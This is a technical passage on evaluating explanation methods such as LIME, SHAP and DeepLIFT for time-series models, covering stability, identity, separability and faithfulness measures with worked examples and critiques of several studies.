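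How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on it, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the machine behind the data needs to see the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that the smoother a model is around its inputs, the stronger the guarantee that SHAP and several other methods give similar explanations for similar inputs. A good stability score may therefore reflect a smooth model more than a good explanation method.

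### Distances between sequences

All these measures require a distance between inputs, and Euclidean distance causes the same problem here as in rank stability. For example, the windows (0, 0, 9, 0) and (0, 9, 0, 0), each with one sensor and four steps, contain the same spike one step apart. The Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{9^2+9^2}\approx 12.7$, while a flat window of zeros is 9 away from either.

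Dynamic time warping aligns two sequences before comparing them. It moves through both in order, may pair one step with several steps of the other sequence, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference:

| Compared with (0, 0, 9, 0) | Euclidean distance | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 9, 0, 0) | 12.7 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 9 | 9 |

The two spike windows could easily come from the same machine. If a sensor reads 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 over five days, its two consecutive four-day windows are [0, 0, 9, 0] and [0, 9, 0, 0]. Each shared reading moves one row towards the start, so Euclidean distance compares each reading in the first window with the next day's reading in the second. The hard-disk study used overlapping windows like these, with 13 of 14 days in common.

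The attributions move as well. If a method attributes the whole output to the spike, the explanations might be (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0). They describe the same event on the same day, yet they are 7.1 apart. Adding noise to the readings avoids this problem because every reading stays in its row, but it does not test the change that an engineer sees each morning. Summing the attributions over time also removes the shift, but it loses the timing of the spike.

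Applying dynamic time warping to the inputs alone is worse, because the input distance becomes 0 and the Lipschitz ratio then requires dividing by zero. Honegger's identity axiom doesn't specify a distance measure, so under this one the two windows would count as identical and would need identical explanations.

Warping the explanations separately can hide errors. If the second explanation wrongly credits the day after the spike and is also (0, 0, 5, 0), its warped distance from the first is 0, so the error goes undetected.

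A better approach is to align the inputs and then pair the attributions the same way. Here the spike at step 3 of the first window is paired with the spike at step 2 of the second. The distance between the correct explanations is then 0. The wrong explanation is 10 away, 5 for the missing credit on the spike and 5 for the credit on the following day. Warping is unnecessary for overlapping windows because the dates already show which readings correspond, so one can compare attributions for only the days the windows share.

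In a window of 100 days, warping treats a spike on day 2 and a spike on day 99 as the same pattern, although an LSTM may rightly respond differently to old and recent spikes. Limiting how far the alignment can shift reduces this problem.

### Short-term and long-term sensitivity

Researchers at Umeå University, one of them also at Aalto University, and a colleague at Örebro designed measures specifically for time series. Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022), in *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, perturb either the older half of a window, which they call long-term, or the newer half, which they call short-term. They then measure how far the explanation moves. For a window $x$, with $S$ for the copies perturbed in the newer half and $N$ for training windows near $x$, maximum short-term sensitivity is

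$$\max\Bigl(\max_{n\in N}\lVert e_x-e_n\rVert_2,\;\max_{s\in S}\lVert e_x-e_s\rVert_2\Bigr)$$

The measure includes only neighbours with the same predicted class. The long-term version replaces $S$ with copies of the sequence perturbed in the older half. Two further measures use averages instead of maxima.

The study tested LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, but not SHAP. The model was a convolutional network that recognises emotional states from 30-step windows of body-sensor data. At ten readings per second, each window lasts three seconds, so the "long-term" half covers only 1.5 seconds.

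LIME and integrated gradients had average maximum sensitivities below 1, while SmoothGrad's were about 12.5 on one data set and 3 on the other. Fouladgar and colleagues suggest this is because LIME and integrated gradients produced much smaller attributions. Unless sensitivity is divided by the size of the explanation, a method can improve its score by returning smaller numbers.

Sensitivity was generally lower for windows of 60 steps than for windows of 30. Scale may partly explain this too, since integrated gradients attributions have a fixed total, which a longer window spreads over more readings.

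The short-term and long-term scores were mostly similar. Both versions include the same training neighbours, and if one of these produces the largest change, the two maxima are equal regardless of the perturbed copies. Similar scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the age of a reading hardly matters.

LIME's scores are also doubtful because it had only 50 samples to estimate 240 coefficients on one data set and 210 on the other. Its explanations must have varied a great deal between runs unless the random numbers were fixed. When Fouladgar and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the perturbations from 0.001 to 0.1, LIME's sensitivity hardly changed, although a hundredfold increase should have had some effect. LIME's sampling noise would explain this, as would training neighbours that dominated the maximum.

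### Heart signals and retrained models

Bragança's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Federal University of Amazonas, *Unified Time Series Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared SHAP, LIME and gradient-based saliency maps on three sets of heart recordings. Three models classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal: boosted trees, a purely convolutional network, and DeepConvLSTM, which passes the signal through three convolutional layers and then two recurrent ones.

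Bragança concludes that SHAP's explanations are more stable than LIME's, whereas LIME had the higher stability score on the hard disks and, by a small margin, in the study of LSTM depth. The results do not contradict each other, because the studies changed different things:

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks (LSTM) | The input, across the whole test set | The trained model | LIME |
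| Engines, by network depth (LSTM) | The input, across 20 engines | The trained model | LIME |
| Gambling deposits (LSTM) | The run, with dropout on | The input and the weights | SHAP |
| Heartbeats, Bragança | The trained model | The input | SHAP |

For Bragança, stability means that explanations of the same heartbeat are similar across different models, or across versions of one model trained with different seeds, settings or data. This is useful for a hospital that retrains its model every few months and does not want the explanations to change each time. But two models can make the same prediction from different parts of a heartbeat, and their accurate explanations should then differ.

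The thesis measures this agreement with dynamic time warping. This is questionable when both explanations concern the same heartbeat, because the signals are already aligned and warping can only hide differences. If one model relies on the peak of the beat and another on the moment before it, the warped distance between their explanations could be close to zero even if both explanations are accurate.

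Bragança's test of local input stability, called "robustness", adds noise to the signal and compares the explanations before and after, using six measures such as mean squared error and cosine similarity. Noise changed the LIME and saliency-map explanations more than the SHAP ones. DeepConvLSTM had the steadiest explanations and the boosted trees the least steady. SHAP's lower sensitivity to noise is evidence in its favour on a partly recurrent model. The ranking may depend on the measure, however, because mean squared error falls when attributions are small, while cosine similarity ignores their size.

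### Two indices from 2026

Two groups have tried to condense stability into a score between 0 and 1. The Explanation Reliability Index, which Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, published in February, converts the average change $\Delta$ in an explanation into

$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The index has separate versions for noise in the input, duplicated features, retrained models, shifts in the data, and time. The version for time, ERI-T, uses the average distance between successive explanations as its $\Delta$. With $e_t$ for the explanation of the input at time $t$, and $T$ inputs in all, this is

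$$\Delta=\frac{d(e_1,e_2)+d(e_2,e_3)+\dots+d(e_{T-1},e_T)}{T-1}$$

The formula does not divide by the change in the inputs, so a machine whose condition changes quickly gets a lower score than a steady one, even if the explanations for both are accurate. With overlapping windows and Euclidean distance, the two explanations that follow the spike are 7.1 apart, which gives a score of 0.12. If the attributions were a tenth as large, the score would be 0.59.

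Sengupta and colleagues show that an explainer that always returns the same numbers scores 1 for reliability, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. In their comparison, a gradient method scored only 0.21 over time, but a linear model trained on the features it ranked highest explained 87% of the variance in the target, while the constant explainer's features explained none.

They also tested SHAP's estimator for neural networks on a two-layer LSTM that forecasts electricity demand in Norway. SHAP's attributions changed by an average of 0.98 under input noise and 0.88 over time, which gave scores of 0.51 and 0.53. Random attributions changed by 6.36 under noise but only 0.006 over time, so they scored 0.99 over time and looked far more reliable than SHAP. The two figures for random attributions are hard to reconcile, because fresh random attributions should differ as much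 between two time steps as between two noisy copies. One of SHAP's changes on another data set is also negative, which is impossible for a distance. The results are therefore weak evidence about how SHAP behaves on an LSTM.

The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability, from March 2026, gives more weight to the features at the top of an explanation. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, reason that a manager reads only the first few reasons for a prediction. The feature ranked $r_j$ gets a weight $w_j$ proportional to $1/r_j$, and the index is

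$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average of }\sum_j w_j\,|e_{x,j}-e_{x',j}|}{\sum_j w_j\,|e_{x,j}|}\right)$$

where the average runs over noisy copies $x'$. For attributions of 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. If the first attribution changes by 1 in every copy, the index is 0.87. If the third does, it is 0.96. Because the formula divides by the size of the explanation, rescaling the attributions has no effect.

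Văduva and colleagues used three business data sets and four kinds of tree ensemble. They made 20 noisy copies of each input, with noise of 3% of each numerical value. Without artificial class balancing, SHAP scored between 0.81 and 0.97, and LIME between 0.52 and 0.83. SHAP scored higher for every model on every data set. Tree SHAP is exact while LIME samples, so part of the gap may come from LIME's variation between runs. None of the models was recurrent, and an LSTM would require a sampling or approximate form of SHAP.

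Random forests have the most stable explanations on both the new index and the Lipschitz ratio, but the two measures give different results for boosted trees. After conversion to a scale where 1 is best, CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, scores 0.31 on the ratio and 0.92 on the index. Văduva and colleagues attribute the difference to unimportant features with volatile attributions, which affect the ratio more than the index. Units may also contribute, because Tree SHAP by default explains random forests in probabilities and boosted trees in log-odds, which cover a much wider range and so raise the ratio.

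They also checked whether the index merely measures how steady the predictions are. For random forests the rank correlation between the two was 0.72, and much of the score therefore reflects the smoothness of the model. For the boosted models it was between 0.33 and 0.44, and many inputs had a steady prediction but an unsteady explanation.

### LSTM and GRU detectors under attack

Random noise seldom shifts an input in the direction that harms a model most, but an attacker looks for that direction. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) trained an LSTM and a GRU to classify windows of five consecutive connections as normal traffic or one of nine kinds of network attack. They then shifted every standardised feature by 0.1 in the direction that most increased the model's error, and compared SHAP explanations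 before and after.

They measured the average absolute change in the attributions and the share of top features that the two explanations had in common. For both networks, this share was mostly between 0 and 0.4, so most of the top features usually changed. The share was slightly higher for the LSTM than for the GRU.

A new explanation is appropriate when an attack changes the prediction, and the measures that succeeded the Lipschitz ratio exclude such cases. Maseno and colleagues labelled windows "adversarial" if the prediction changed and "normal" if it did not. The attributions for adversarial windows mostly changed by a medium amount. The changes for normal windows varied more, and some were larger, even though the predicted class stayed the same.

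The apparent instability in SHAP may come from sampling rather than from the attack. This part of the study used Kernel SHAP with only 100 sampled coalitions per explanation. If each connection had 40 features, a window would have 200 inputs, twice the number of coalitions. Two runs on the same unaltered window could then easily produce different top features. Explaining each original window twice would show how much of the change comes from sampling and how much from the attack.

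## Whether the three scores show that an explanation is true to the model

Identity, separability and stability compare explanations with one another, with the inputs or with the predicted classes. They do not measure faithfulness, which is whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest are the ones the model relied on. Two simple constructions prove that a method can score perfectly on all three without being faithful.

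### Two explainers that pass every check

The copying explainer returns the input as the explanation. If a window contains a temperature of 0.8 and a vibration of 0.3, the attributions are 0.8 and 0.3. The same window always gets the same explanation and different windows always get different ones, so identity and separability are both 100%. The distance between two explanations equals the distance between their inputs, so the rank correlation is 1 for every window. The highest average correlation Solís-Martín and colleagues found for a real method on engine data was 0.653.

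The copying explainer does not use the model, so it would give the same explanations for a network that predicts failure from high temperatures as for one that ignores temperature. Honegger's distance between objects also includes their predictions, so the correlation could fall below 1 in that version, but it would stay high as long as the features make up most of the distance.

The class-code explainer does the same for classification. For an input $x$ with predicted class $p(x)$, it returns

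$$e(x)=c_{p(x)}+\delta x$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector for each class and $\delta$ is a tiny number. Take the hard-disk model, with its four classes and 126 readings between −1 and 1. Let the code for Good be 100 for the first reading and 0 for the rest, the code for Very Fair 100 for the second reading, and so on, with $\delta=0.001$. Two explanations from the same class are then at most $0.001\times2\sqrt{126}\approx0.02$ apart, while explanations from different classes are about 141 apart. Any of Honegger's clustering algorithms would recover the classes perfectly, and the small multiple of the input keeps every explanation distinct.

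This explainer would score 100% on identity, stability and separability, which neither LIME nor SHAP did on the disks. It queries the LSTM only for the predicted class, and it attributes every healthy prediction to the first reading, whether or not the network uses that reading.

### What passing and failing prove

The two constructed explainers show that the axioms are not sufficient, which is consistent with Honegger, who presented them as necessary but not sufficient. A necessary condition can still rule out bad methods. Separability, for example, rules out an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input.

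For this defence to work, however, a failed check has to indicate a fault. Separability and cluster stability do not meet that standard, because accurate explanations can violate both. Identity looks safer, since the exact attributions for a fixed model and input cannot change. But LIME and Kernel SHAP often return estimates, and an estimate can vary while being right on average. If $\phi$ is the exact attribution and $\hat\phi$ the estimate, the average squared error over many runs is

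$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]=\bigl(E[\hat\phi]-\phi\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

Identity tests only whether an explanation has error that varies between runs, which averaging over several runs can reduce. It does not detect constant error, which remains after averaging.

Being right on average also means less for LIME than for SHAP. SHAP's estimates approximate the Shapley value for the chosen replacement values. LIME's average approaches the coefficients it would get from unlimited samples, but a linear model with those coefficients may still describe the network badly.

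Some published figures seem to show faithful explanations that fail identity. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough* (Kundu and Hoque, 2023) explained predictions of engine life from four models, none of them recurrent. For the neural network, LIME had fidelity scores of 0.89 to 0.91 but identity scores of 0.05 to 0.08. The gap was even larger for Anchors, which explains predictions with if-then rules.

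These figures are weak evidence, though. Fidelity here is the share of an explanation's top features that are also among the model's top "ground truth" weights, but a neural network has no such list of weights. The paper gives no source for the list. Three of LIME's four fidelity scores for boosted trees also match SHAP's to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The argument against treating identity as necessary depends on the error formula above.

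The DFKI catalogue of explanation metrics also keeps the three checks apart from faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. For the catalogue, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly, but none of Honegger's checks is in them:

| Honegger's check | Group in the catalogue | Quality it measures |
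|---|---|---|
| Identity | Setup consistency | Consistency over repeated runs |
| Separability | Input contrastivity | Plausibility, and partly fidelity |
| Stability | Neighbourhood continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs |

Plausibility means agreement with human expectations. One such expectation, according to DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, is that different inputs should have different explanations. The scheme also places separability among the metrics that are "fully independent of the model", and a test that does not use the model cannot distinguish an explanation of the model from a copy of the input.

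The entry for stability fits rank stability better than cluster stability. Two windows with the same predicted class need not be neighbours at all.

### Removing the inputs that matter

The usual way to test faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Selectivity, in the engine studies, was a test of this kind, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that proposed some version of it. Suppose a network gives a failure probability of 0.90, and two explanations rank its inputs differently (the numbers are invented):

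| Readings removed | Probability, explanation A | Probability, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The average drop is 0.57 for A and 0.22 for B, so A's ranking is more faithful. Removing readings in random order gives a baseline. Removing the lowest-ranked readings first shows whether the explanation has left out something the model relies on, because the prediction should hardly change until the important readings are removed.

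The copying explainer would do badly here because it ranks readings by size. If the network relies on a small reading, that reading would be among the last removed.

A related test, faithfulness correlation, replaces many random subsets $B$ of the inputs with baseline values. It then correlates the two quantities

$$\sum_{i\in B}e_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)-f(x_B)$$

where $e_i$ is the attribution of input $i$ and $x_B$ is the altered input. A high correlation means that subsets with a larger total attribution have a larger effect on the output.

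Both tests have the same problem as LIME and SHAP, because they have to replace a removed reading with another value. Suppose a machine warms up slowly, with temperatures of 70.1, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.6 degrees, and the average in the training data is 55. Replacing the third reading with the average creates a fall of about 15 degrees and a full recovery one step later. If no machine in the training data did this, the LSTM has had no chance to learn a sensible response. The jump also changes the gates and the cell state, which carry its effect into later steps. The prediction may therefore change a lot because the new window is unusual, rather than because the original reading was important.

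A more realistic value causes the opposite problem. Replacing 70.4 with 70.45, the midpoint between the two neighbours, will hardly change the prediction even if the network depends heavily on temperature, because the neighbouring readings contain nearly the same information.

The choice of replacement value can also favour one method. A SHAP attribution is an average of the changes in the model's output when inputs are replaced, so SHAP has an advantage in a removal test that uses the same replacement values.

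One remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data and train a new model, so that it learns from data with those gaps. If its accuracy falls sharply, the features were important. But the new model may learn to use a backup sensor that the original ignored, in which case the test provides little information about the original. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that retraining evaluates an explanation method on average, not its explanation of a particular prediction.

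Another test randomises the network's weights instead of removing parts of the input. An explanation that stays the same afterwards cannot depend on anything the network learned. The copying explainer fails this test, while the class-code explainer's output changes noticeably only when the predicted class does. Passing does not prove faithfulness either, because the explanations would also change if an explainer simply multiplied the input by one arbitrary weight of the network.

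### Ranking intrusion alerts with an LSTM

Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues measured both the faithfulness and the robustness of explanations for an LSTM in their 2025 conference paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. The LSTM separates important security alerts from irrelevant ones, using 60 days of data from Tallinn University of Technology. It classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly.

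The group explained 2,000 test alerts with LIME, SHAP's DeepExplainer, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. It measured robustness by max sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation among inputs within a distance of 0.1 that have the same predicted class. Lower values are better. Monotonicity is usually computed as the share of cases in which the predicted probability keeps rising as features are added back in order of importance.

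| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Max sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 ± 0.268 | 78.4% | 0.0008 ± 0.0004 |
| LIME | 0.421 ± 0.184 | 59.6% | 0.362 ± 0.115 |
| SHAP | 0.396 ± 0.293 | 64.5% | 0.025 ± 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.176 ± 0.382 | 73.7% | 0.177 ± 0.251 |

DeepLIFT ranks first for both faithfulness correlation and robustness, and no other method has the same rank on both. LIME ranks second for faithfulness correlation and last for robustness. Someone who chose between LIME and SHAP by robustness alone would choose SHAP, although LIME has a slightly higher faithfulness correlation.

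The two faithfulness measures also disagree with each other. Both rank DeepLIFT first, but monotonicity then ranks integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME in that order, while faithfulness correlation ranks those three in reverse. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.2, compared with 0.4 between faithfulness correlation and robustness and 0.8 between monotonicity and robustness. These values are weak evidence because they come from only four methods, but they show that a method's faithfulness ranking can depend on the measure used.

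The difference between LIME and SHAP is also small. Kalakoti and colleagues report an extremely low p-value for it, but with 2,000 alerts, even a slight difference is statistically significant. The p-value also applies only to this one trained network.

The robustness scores have two weaknesses. Max sensitivity is lower for methods that return smaller attributions, and LIME's score may include variation between runs.

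The group also compared the top five features in each explanation with five that security analysts had named as important. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included 3.4 of them, LIME's 2.6, SHAP's 2.4 and integrated gradients' 1.7. This overlap measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation should score badly if the LSTM relies on features that analysts ignore.

It is unclear how much the study shows about sequences, because the LSTM may have processed each alert separately. The paper does not describe windows of successive alerts, and the explanations list features without time steps. The researchers did not measure identity or separability, so the results do not show whether those scores correlate with faithfulness.

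### Reasons or labels

Cluster stability is meant to give high scores to methods whose explanations differ between classes because the model's reasons differ. But the class-code explainer shows that explanations can also form distinct groups based on the labels alone.

SHAP's explanations also partly contain the label, because of local accuracy. Suppose a model's failure probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 and the base value is 0.3. The attributions for the failure output add up to about 0.7 for each predicted failure and −0.3 for each healthy machine. An explainer that always gave this whole amount to the first sensor would produce two perfectly distinct groups. Good cluster stability therefore does not show that SHAP divided the amount correctly among the sensors. A removal test within each class would be more informative. If removing the top-ranked readings from the predicted failures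 does not lower the failure probability, the groups reflect the labels rather than the readings behind the model's predictions.

One can also explain the same input once for each class and compare the results, which the DFKI catalogue treats as a separate metric, output contrastivity. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, did this for five language models that classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. The models are transformers, which process a text without a recurrent state. The study's measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

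$$\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the importance of word $i$ for the two classes. If two words have importances of 0.8 and 0.2 for "positive" and 0.2 and 0.8 for "negative", the divergence is 0.83. If the importances are the same for both classes, it is 0.

The formula needs positive numbers, but attributions can be negative, and the paper does not explain how they were converted. The conversion especially matters for SHAP because, in a two-class model that outputs probabilities, the exact Shapley values for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed. Ignoring the signs would give a divergence of 0, while keeping only the positive values would leave the two classes with no words in common and make the divergence infinite. SHAP's published scores for film reviews, 0.54 to 0.67, therefore depend on which conversion was used.

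On the largest model, layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest contrastivity for film reviews (0.94) but the worst robustness (0.91, where 0 is best). Maps of the model's attention weights had the best robustness (0.007) and the lowest contrastivity (0.04). Their low contrastivity is expected because attention weights do not depend on which class is being explained. An explanation can therefore be very stable partly because it ignores the difference between classes.

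The study does not test faithfulness by removing words. Its "consistency" measure correlates differences in attention between two trained models with differences in their explanations. Attention maps score 0.9999 on this measure, but using them as the explanations amounts to comparing attention with itself.

### What a combined score hides

Mersha and colleagues combine their four measures into a weighted sum with equal weights, after subtracting the robustness score from 1 so that higher is better. For film reviews and the largest model, the formula gives:

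| Measure | Relevance propagation | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human annotators | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Consistency | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Contrastivity | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 1 − robustness score | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.55** | **0.52** |

The two methods have almost equal totals but opposite strengths. One produces explanations that distinguish the classes but change with small edits to the text. The other's explanations hardly change, but they do not distinguish the classes. The paper's formula gives its reported total for SHAP, but not the 0.68 it reports for relevance propagation.

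Kundu and Hoque avoid weights by ranking LIME, SHAP and Anchors on fidelity, stability, consistency and identity, then merging the four rankings in two ways. The Borda method gives each explanation method points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. The Kemeny method looks for the overall order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the separate rankings. The trust score is the agreement between the merged ranking and a reference ranking, which the paper does not specify.

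For one batch of ten engine predictions, SHAP came first on identity, separability and fidelity, and LIME came first on stability. With two points for first place and one for second, SHAP gets 7 points, LIME 5 and Anchors 0. Without fidelity, which measures whether the explanations reflect the model, the totals would be 5, 4 and 0, and SHAP would still come first.

Adding the copying explainer as a fourth candidate makes the problem plain. Suppose it comes last on fidelity. Its identity is perfect, and so is its consistency, which here means similarity across models. Stability is the Lipschitz ratio, for which lower is better. If the explainer multiplies every copied reading by 0.01, its ratio is 0.01, compared with 0.328 for LIME. With three points for first place, the Borda count becomes:

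| Measure | SHAP | LIME | Anchors | Copying explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stability | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Consistency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Identity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **1** | **9** |

The copying explainer ranks first. It would also rank first under the Kemeny method, because it beats each of the others on three of the four measures.

Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine metrics. One option they list is the harmonic mean, which penalises a single bad score more heavily than the ordinary average does. If an explanation scores 1 on each of the three checks and 0.05 on faithfulness, the ordinary average is 0.76 and the harmonic mean is 0.17.

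They also regard fidelity as the foundation of any evaluation, which suggests a simpler rule of comparing identity, separability and stability only among methods that reach a minimum level of fidelity. Few metrics have an agreed threshold for a good explanation, so the minimum would have to come from a baseline, such as the score of a random ranking on the same windows.
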